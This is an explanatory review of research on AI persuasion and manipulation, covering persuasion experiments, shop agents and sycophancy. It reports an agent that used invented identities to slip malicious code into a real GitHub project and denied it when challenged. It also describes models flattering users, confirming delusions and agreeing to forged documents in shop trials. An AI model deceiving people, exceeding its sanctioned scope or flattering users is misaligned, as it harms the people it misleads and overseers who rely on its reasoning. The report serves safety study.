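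Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports on a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which AI messages led people to moderate their political views, but tailored messages and long conversations worked no better than one basic argument. In the *Science* study, by contrast, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The *Science* study was far larger, which is a reason to give it more weight, but the disagreement suggests that the advantage of conversation depends on the topic or on how the model argues.

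Real elections also seem to produce smaller shifts. AIhub describes a *Nature* study of more than 2,300 Americans in which chatbots argued for a candidate two months before the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. People have presumably heard more about presidential candidates than about most policy proposals, so a chatbot has less new information to give them.

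Knowing that the other party is an AI doesn't seem to protect people much. Chen and colleagues told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a human, and found no difference in persuasion. An explicit warning may work better. In the experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a general warning before a model tried to change their minds, and the warning helped protect them from being persuaded.

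### From opinions to signatures and donations

To report a changed opinion on a 100-point scale, a participant only has to move a slider. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues therefore asked models to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, a participant had to visit a separate website, enter a name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and press a button to sign. In two experiments with a total of 14,779 British adults, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other.

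The models and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few combinations, a moderate correlation could easily have gone unnoticed, but other results support the finding. In the second experiment, arguing from facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model mix all the strategies got the most signatures, at 23.7 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

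A model that barely changes anyone's opinions in a developer's tests might still prompt people to do things they already half wanted to do, and some of them could be considering something harmful. The developer therefore can't conclude from those tests that the model is unable to get people to act.

The donation experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans* compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers whose firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each of 2,888 participants received a £1 bonus and decided how much of it to give to the charity. People who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. The AI's effect is given as nearly three times the canvassers' in the first version of the paper and more than three times in the latest. Both ratios are uncertain because the canvassers'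 true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of about 15 pence between the AI and the canvassers is much more certain.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that giving away fractions of a pound may reveal little about real donations. This is fair, particularly because the researchers had only just given participants the money. The petition is a somewhat better test, since people had to sign with their real names and got unwanted emails as a result, but signing is still a small commitment. Neither study tested whether people would do something expensive, dangerous or against the rules of their job.

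### How long the effects last

In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. Chen and colleagues found that somewhat more than half of their chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up, contacting their participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 people who answered the opinion questions, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and those who had talked to the AI donated no more of it than the others did.

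These figures are reassuring about how much a single conversation can change someone's politics. They don't rule out a larger effect from regular use, because nobody in these experiments had an ongoing relationship with the chatbot. Many harms also don't require a lasting effect, since someone persuaded to sign a petition, send money or share a password has already done it by the time they regret it.

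### Paid listeners and real users

Most of these experiments paid people to sit through a political argument, and such attention is hard to get outside a survey. Chen and colleagues tested this by advertising a political chatbot on Meta's platforms. They spent $199.74 and got 55 people to write at least one message. When they offered $1 for a conversation, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages.

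Even so, they estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for campaign videos. This comparison assumes that a video shown as an advertisement would have only 1% of its effect in the survey, the most pessimistic estimate from 12 experts, but that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. At the experts' median estimate of 14%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

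Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuasiveness is the easy part and that getting people's attention is difficult. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) likewise predicts that changing public opinion durably and at scale will remain hard, since most people will continue to follow little political news. These are good reasons to doubt that chatbots will swing elections soon, but weaker reasons for a developer to relax about a chatbot that people already use, because its users started the conversation and are paying attention. More importantly, the experiments measure how persuasive a model can be when it is told to persuade. Developers of ordinary chatbots don't give that instruction, so the experiments don't show how much persuasion takes place in everyday use.

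Some evidence comes from outside paid surveys. Linch describes a covert study in which Zurich researchers had GPT-4o post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The AI accounts changed minds more often than about 98% of real users. The accounts also used false identities, including that of a rape victim, and the researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash. The forum's users were not paid, but they had come to have their views challenged, so they may have been unusually easy to persuade.

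Linch nevertheless places today's AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, mainly because there is so little sign of its influence in the world. This is compatible with the experiments because they measured one conversation at a time, while Linch's definition of persuasion includes building relationships, capturing mass attention and inventing ideologies. The single conversation is more relevant to whether a chat window can be closed.

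### One person and one act

An average effect of 13.9 points could mean that everybody moved by about 14 points, or that one person in five moved by 70 and the rest didn't move at all. The experiments cannot show directly which happened, because researchers can't observe the same person both with and without the conversation.

The petition results allow a slightly firmer conclusion. Let *a* be the share of people who would sign only if the AI tried to persuade them, and *b* the share who would sign only if it didn't, perhaps because they dislike being pushed. The experiment measures the difference:

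$$a - b = 0.197$$

Since *b* cannot be negative, *a* must be at least 19.7%, give or take sampling error. So for at least about one participant in five, the conversation determined whether they signed. We don't know which participants they were, but most of them probably supported the cause already.

Getting a particular person to do a particular thing is a different problem. Suppose an attacker wants to talk a system administrator into resetting another employee's password. She doesn't already want to do it, she could lose her job, and her employer may have trained her to refuse. These experiments don't suggest that an AI would succeed with her one time in five. But the attacker may not need her in particular. If any of 500 employees would do, and each independently had a 1% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one gives in is over 99%.

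The researchers gave the models only a few facts about each participant, such as age, party and a short explanation of their views, so the small effect of personalisation doesn't show that models are bad at influencing individuals. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year may have told it about their debts, their marriage and their quarrel with their boss. None of these experiments tested what a model could do with that kind of information, or asked it to get someone to do something they had good reason to refuse. Ethics committees would rightly reject most such experiments, so we should expect much of the evidence to come from simulations and real incidents.

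## What happens when models and people try to manipulate each other?

Until 2026, people who asked whether an AI could trick someone into doing something relied mostly on two old examples. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had claimed to have impaired vision so that a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit would solve a test meant to keep out bots, but a researcher was operating the website for the model. In earlier, informal role-plays, Yudkowsky played a confined AI and talked some volunteer gatekeepers into letting it out, but both players were human and he never published the transcripts.

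Neither example shows how a model acting alone would treat someone who didn't know about the experiment. AISI accidentally produced such a case in July 2026.

### The July 2026 tests

AISI ran an exercise 122 times with seven models to measure how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions the agents directed at real people and organisations. Nearly all came from Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners.

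| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine runs out of 43 is about 21%, but the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. One Mythos 5 agent also took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort.

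That effort began after the testers mistakenly told the agent that the intended way into the network was off limits, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's own investigation. After permitted methods failed, the agent concluded that it could get in by adding malicious code to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and jointly edit software. The project belonged to developers who had nothing to do with the test. iTnews attributes the mix-up to coincidental matches between the developers' details and things the agent had found on the simulated network.

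The agent could not add the code itself, because a project's maintainer decides which changes to accept. So it submitted the code under an invented identity, presented it as an ordinary improvement, and emailed the developers posing as a human user.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, was the first person to object. More than 20 employers had turned him down for internships that summer, and he was looking for projects to improve his CV. He noticed the hidden code and posted a public warning. The agent denied the accusation, and a second invented person backed up the first. Demir told Reuters (2026) that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, he ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it,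 and concluded that he had been right. The maintainer rejected the change for security reasons. The agent was still pressing for approval when it reached the run's text limit.

AISI (2026) returned to the incident in October and still reported no real-world harm.

### What one refusal tells us

The experiments on persuasion left open whether an AI could get someone to do something they had good reason to refuse. In this case, a model tried and the maintainer refused. One refusal is weak evidence that such attempts usually fail, because some people would still refuse even if nine in ten attempts succeeded.

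The agent easily produced a plausible story and a second person to back it up, and it made a well-informed student doubt himself. The attempt still failed because Demir could check the code without trusting anyone in the discussion. Many of a chatbot's claims are harder to check. Someone who receives plausible advice about a contract or a colleague's motives, for example, usually can't test it safely before acting on it.

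AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on human vigilance. In Demir's case it also depended on luck, because nobody had assigned him to review the project.

Unlike a model in a plain chat window, the agent could open accounts and write to strangers. A chat window also makes it harder to invent supporters, because the user can see that every message comes from the same model. Withholding internet access would have prevented the episode, and according to Bot Mutiny, AISI has committed to running such tests offline until it has stronger controls. But the final step of the plan needed a person's approval, which internet access could not replace. A model without tools could recommend the same harmful change to a maintainer who asked it for advice.

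### Conditions that made the behaviour more likely

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and behaviour. Ordinary users don't get the models in this form. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5, its generally available model, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. Anthropic is judging its own product, but the claim is plausible here because the agent was openly writing malicious code.

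The difficulty of the task probably contributed too, since an agent that believes it has no permitted way to reach its goal has more reason to try a forbidden one. But some agents took unsanctioned actions even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need to be told.

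AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. iTnews reports that AISI had scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for behaviour it might have missed. At least one other case besides the July incident came from a test. Bot Mutiny notes that in October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The company took two months to detect and report it.

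### Did the agent think the people were real?

An agent that lies to what it believes are characters in a game is less alarming than one that knowingly lies to people. The agent's written reasoning contains evidence for both interpretations. According to iTnews, it judged at one point that GitHub was probably the real site, yet it still seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise.

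Later experiments make the innocent reading harder to accept. During a long task, a model's working record grows too large, so the software periodically replaces it with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary in the transcript at the point where the agent was about to submit its code. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. Then they either let the model continue, with another program simulating the results of its actions, or asked it directly whether the attack was in scope and would harm anyone.

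After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it continued the task instead of answering a question, it kept up the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. A tester who had only asked questions would have wrongly predicted that it would stop.

A direct order worked much better than evidence. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 samples. Developers should therefore state such limits explicitly, but they shouldn't rely on a limit that fails 12% of the time where the harm would be serious.

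Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This result depends partly on the wording of the question. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5 and two other Claude models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

The researchers also examined the reasons models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent. But a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it is not evidence either way. Mythos 5 gave more of these bad arguments than any other model tested, and every bad argument the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had merely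 been careless, some of its mistakes should have favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks. They concede that their evidence for this is indirect, since they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. Whatever the cause, the pattern is a problem for anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning, because a false but innocent-sounding explanation may also satisfy the monitor.

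### Early warnings work better than late ones

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day as AISI's follow-up. Anthropic replayed the transcript many times from different starting points, without real internet access. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points, but in only 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. It also reports that when replays started from the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of them, and in 5% when the transcript made clear that the developers were real.

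This seems to conflict with AISI's finding that 16 additions made no difference. Timing is the most likely explanation, because AISI made its additions when the agent had already prepared the code and was about to submit it. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up a kind of "momentum". But timing may not be the whole explanation, because one team edited a summary and the other edited the model's own reasoning.

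If Anthropic is right about momentum, the target of such an attack will have trouble stopping it by objecting. By the time someone like Demir speaks up, the agent has already done most of its work. In July, the agent responded to his warning by changing its code and arguing with him.

### Other models in simulated tests

Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 simulated scenarios, with another model's help, to find out whether the incident was a one-off. Each scenario gave a model a security challenge with a defined target and a history of failed attempts. The researchers counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

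| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

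A low rate in this table isn't always reassuring. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver the code, mostly because it met or expected practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same attitude might get past them. By contrast, Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful.

The newer Claude models also raised the possibility that they were taking an alignment test, a test of whether they behave as intended, much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. The later models may have become better behaved or better at recognising when researchers are watching, and the experiment cannot separate the two. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet.

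The figures also measure only how often models try, not how often a person would have given in. A program simulated the outside world, including any reviewers the model tried to influence.

### A shop with simulated customers

People also manipulate models, and the best-known examples come from shops. Backlund and Petersson (2025), of the company Andon Labs, built *Vending-Bench*, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine. The model starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. Another model writes the suppliers' replies. An equation simulates the customers, calculating sales from prices, the weather and the day of the week.

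Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original test, finished with about $2,200 on average over five runs. A person who tried the task once finished with $844. The models' results varied widely, and some runs failed after a model misunderstood a delivery date and never recovered. But all these failures began with the model. The simulated customers could only choose whether to buy a drink, and couldn't ask for a discount, invent a rule or claim to be the boss.

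### The same job among real people

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs ran Project Vend, an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Staff could message the model and soon found it easy to persuade. They got discount codes by asking for them, talked it into applying discounts after the sale, and received some items free. One employee asked for a tungsten cube, others followed, and the model stocked up on metal cubes that it then sold at a loss. The business began with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

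Manipulation explains only part of the loss. The model also told customers to send money to a payment account that it had made up, and it passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that would have cost about $15. The trial was not a controlled comparison with *Vending-Bench* either, because the model, the products and the length of the trial all differed. Still, the simulation could not have revealed that the model would give away its stock to people who asked politely.

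*The Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in its newsroom in late 2025, and the journalists pushed the model harder. One reporter spent more than 140 messages convincing it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It then announced a promotion that made everything free. A colleague told it that charging for goods broke a company rule, and the prices stayed at zero. The model also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. The business lost more than $1,000.

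These people knew they were testing a machine, and many were trying to break it for fun. An ordinary shop would attract fewer pranks, but it might also attract customers with more to gain from tricking the machine.

### What the later versions fixed

In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic used newer models and gave the shopkeeper better records of its costs, stock and customers. It also made the model follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. Money-losing weeks largely disappeared. A second AI agent acted as chief executive, and the number of discounts fell by about 80%. However, this agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic credited the shop's improvement more to the procedures than to the agent.

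Procedures help because they replace a judgement that a customer can influence with a polite request with a check against fixed facts, such as what the shop paid for a can of drink. The supervisor was a weaker safeguard because it was another language model with much the same tendency to please people.

The newsroom trial exposed this weakness. After the first losses, the *Journal* received a version with a newer model and an AI chief executive. A reporter then produced forged documents, including minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the chief executive's authority. The two agents discussed the documents and accepted them, and everything was free again. Anthropic's staff similarly persuaded the shopkeeper that a vote had made one of their colleagues its chief executive.

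A designer who has read about the forged minutes can add a rule against accepting such documents, or put a forger into the next simulation. Andon Labs did something similar in a later version of *Vending-Bench*, which includes suppliers who try to overcharge. Such additions make simulations more useful, but each one is based on a trick that somebody has already thought of.

People caused these losses, but they also prevented some. When an Anthropic employee proposed a contract to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price, both agents supported it until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Like Demir, that person had no formal duty to check the agents' work. Removing everyone from these deployments would have prevented the forged minutes, but then nobody would have told the agents about the onion law.

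## What happens when people act on a model's answers over time?

In the shop experiments, customers set out to trick the model, but a conversation can also go badly when neither side is trying to manipulate the other. For example, someone might ask a chatbot what to do about a quarrel, follow the advice, then describe how it went and ask what to do next. The second question depends on the first answer, so the model has influenced its next input without using tools or having any aim of its own.

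*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, in which users handed over their love lives in this way. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, the model wrote complete romantic messages, including emojis, and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. Users seem to have sent the messages with few changes and returned for the next instruction. The model's only information about the other person came from replies to text it had written.

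Users also change the model's behaviour. Within a conversation, the model responds to all the text so far, so if it agrees with a user's suspicion, that agreement becomes part of what it responds to when the user asks the next question. Over months, developers who haven't frozen the model's weights may also train new versions on users' ratings.

The evidence is mixed on how often people act on a model's advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. It also cites a study in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with poor justifications. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither AI nor human advice changed what people did when they had a real incentive. People may overstate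 how much advice they follow, or may follow it mainly when they have little to lose.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Machine-learning researchers have a theory of a simple version of this loop. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, if a traffic app forecasts that a side road will be quick, drivers turn onto it and the road fills up.

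Developers ordinarily measure a model's error on data that don't depend on the model. Perdomo and colleagues drop that assumption. They write θ for the model's parameters and *D*(θ) for the distribution of outcomes once people have acted on its predictions. The performative risk is the model's average loss on those outcomes:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(Z;\theta)]$$

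Here *Z* is an outcome and ℓ measures how far off the prediction was. When outcomes shift, developers usually retrain the model on new data, which shifts the outcomes again. The process can settle only at a performatively stable model, one that is already the best fit to the outcomes its own predictions produce:

$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,[\ell(Z;\theta)]$$

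Suppose the side road takes 30 − 0.5θ minutes when the app forecasts θ minutes. A forecast of 10 attracts so many drivers that the trip takes 25. The app then forecasts 25, fewer drivers come, and the trip takes 17.5. The next two trips take 21.25 and 19.4, and the forecasts settle at 20. If drivers reacted three times as strongly, so that the trip took 50 − 1.5θ minutes, a forecast of 18 would lead to trips of 23, then 15.5, then 26.75, and the error would grow each time. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles down if outcomes respond weakly enough to the predictions.

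A stable and accurate forecast can still be a bad one. Suppose users ask a chatbot whether a strained friendship will survive, and the answer affects how hard they try to save it, so that friendships given a 70% chance survive 70% of the time, and likewise for any other forecast *p*. Every forecast is then well calibrated. The average squared error is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at both 100%, where every friendship survives, and 0%, where every friendship ends. A developer who scored the chatbot on accuracy would therefore give it a perfect score even if its forecasts led every friendship to end. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves a related general result, that a predictor can be well calibrated on the outcomes it shapes and still have the worst possible performative risk.

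Real users follow a model less closely than the theory assumes, and a chatbot mostly gives advice and explanations rather than probabilities, so we can't use the theory to estimate how strong the effect is in practice. But it does show a problem with checking a model's advice against what happened next. If a chatbot tells someone that their partner is manipulative, that person may become cold, receive cold replies, and return to the chatbot with what looks like proof that it was right.

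### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best documented case of users' approval changing a model for the worse took place at OpenAI. On 25 April 2025, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI said 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. A member of OpenAI's user forum complained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* that it called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations in praise of hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

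OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the use of memory and newer data. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

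An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users' ratings score them at 0.6 and 0.8. If the ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the frank reply scores 0.8 − 0.2*w* and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.3*w*. Training favours the frank reply until *w* passes 0.6, and the flattering one after that. Two changes that each raised *w* from zero to 0.35 would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would raise it to 0.7, and training would favour flattery.

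Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model through prepared questions, including those for behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users seeking help to do direct harm. The company decided that users' approval outweighed the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

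The A/B test was a poor safeguard here because, like the new training signal, it largely measured whether people liked a reply at the time. A user might need weeks to discover that enthusiastic support for leaving a job had been bad advice. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

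OpenAI watched early use for two days and had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the flattering model for up to five days. OpenAI didn't estimate in its review how many of them acted on the model's answers.

A frozen model couldn't have drifted this way. But a developer who had frozen ChatGPT on 26 April would have kept the flattery, so freezing helps only if the developer already knows the current version is sound.

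### Counting people in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health emergency or of unusual attachment to the model. The percentages below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted them into numbers of people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

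| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide covers more than the user figure because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. One person can appear in several rows, so the rows can't be added up.

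OpenAI warns that detecting such rare conversations means accepting some false alarms, and that small differences in method can change the results a lot. Suppose 700 in a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. It would flag 630 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. The total, about 1,630, would be more than twice the true number, even though the detector would classify about 99.9% of users correctly.

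Some of ChatGPT's 800 million users would be in crisis in any given week even if chatbots didn't exist, so even a perfect count would show only how many people in distress use it. It is more useful for a developer to know how the model responds in those conversations. OpenAI estimates that after an update, GPT-5 gave replies that fell short of the company's guidelines 65% to 80% less often. Clinicians who graded replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so there is some doubt about what a good reply would have been.

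### Looking for influence in ordinary conversations

Sharma and colleagues tried to measure influence more directly, using 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They studied disempowerment, which they define as a person coming to hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. They couldn't see users' lives or values, so they mostly measured potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes. Claude models rated each conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe, and the researchers saw only summaries of groups of conversations. On a test set, over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard for such a short scale.

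Severe potential for distorting reality, such as confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorting value judgements or actions was less common, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

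OpenAI measured the share of users in a week, while Sharma and colleagues measured the share of conversations. A person may have dozens of conversations in a week, so a rate of one conversation in 1,300 could mean that many people have one such conversation or that a few have them daily.

In the cases of reality distortion, the model tended to agree with what the user already believed and rarely invented something false. The user then returned with a bolder version of the belief, and most of these conversations escalated. Some users moved from a vague suspicion to an elaborate theory of surveillance while the model replied with words like "CONFIRMED". When users delegated judgements or actions, the conversations were mostly stable, and users came back for the next decision rather than a bigger one.

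The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users had apparently adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the model had drafted and then regretting it. These are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to tell the chatbot.

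Users' ratings help explain why OpenAI's thumbs-up signal was risky. In a separate sample of over 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only where users had judged or acted in ways that conflicted with their values, and in these conversations users often expressed regret. Training on ratings will therefore tend to reduce the harms that users notice, but it may increase others.

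Training does not necessarily make disempowering replies more common. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which Anthropic trains to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the replies it scored highest. This made disempowering replies neither much more common nor much rarer. The share of user-rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether the cause was a change in the models, in the users, or only in the kind of user who leaves a rating.

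### What the trials found

Randomised trials are valuable here because transcripts can't show what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice) with a type of topic (free choice, a daily personal topic or a daily non-personal topic).

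After adjusting for time spent, the voice groups ended slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than the text group, though these advantages shrank among heavier users. People assigned personal topics ended a little lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. Across all groups, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

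The trial provides the least support for this last finding, which attracts the most concern. Participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to longer conversations rather than the reverse. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it also can't show whether people would have been better off without one. Most participants did little more than the task required. The average participant used the chatbot for 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28, far below the compulsive use that Sharma and colleagues describe.

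Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, avoided some of these problems by taking AI away. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or, in the control group, a single day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group (p = 0.028), roughly enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. That group also reported seeing more people in person. Time spent working, emotional state and general well-being didn't change significantly.

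Few of these people were using ChatGPT as a companion. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said they had asked friends, family or colleagues the questions they would normally have asked the AI. If that explains the result, a model can make somebody slightly lonelier by correctly answering practical questions, and testing its answers would not reveal this effect.

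The effect is small, though, and relies on self-reports. Participants knew which group they were in and may have guessed what the researchers expected. A follow-up two weeks later found a somewhat larger difference in loneliness (0.16 standard deviations), but only 66% of the control group answered it, compared with 76% of the two-week group. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. It found no overall difference in loneliness or relationships.

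### Did the chatbot cause it?

The most alarming evidence comes from individual cases. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* mentions a lawsuit by the family of an American high school student, who allege that ChatGPT guided him to take his own life. Developers have introduced age limits since such cases became public. These cases can show what a model wrote to a particular person, which may be damning, but not how common such harm is, because they reach the public through lawsuits and newspapers. If one in a million users came to serious harm, there would be 800 cases among 800 million users, enough for a newspaper to report one every day for two years.

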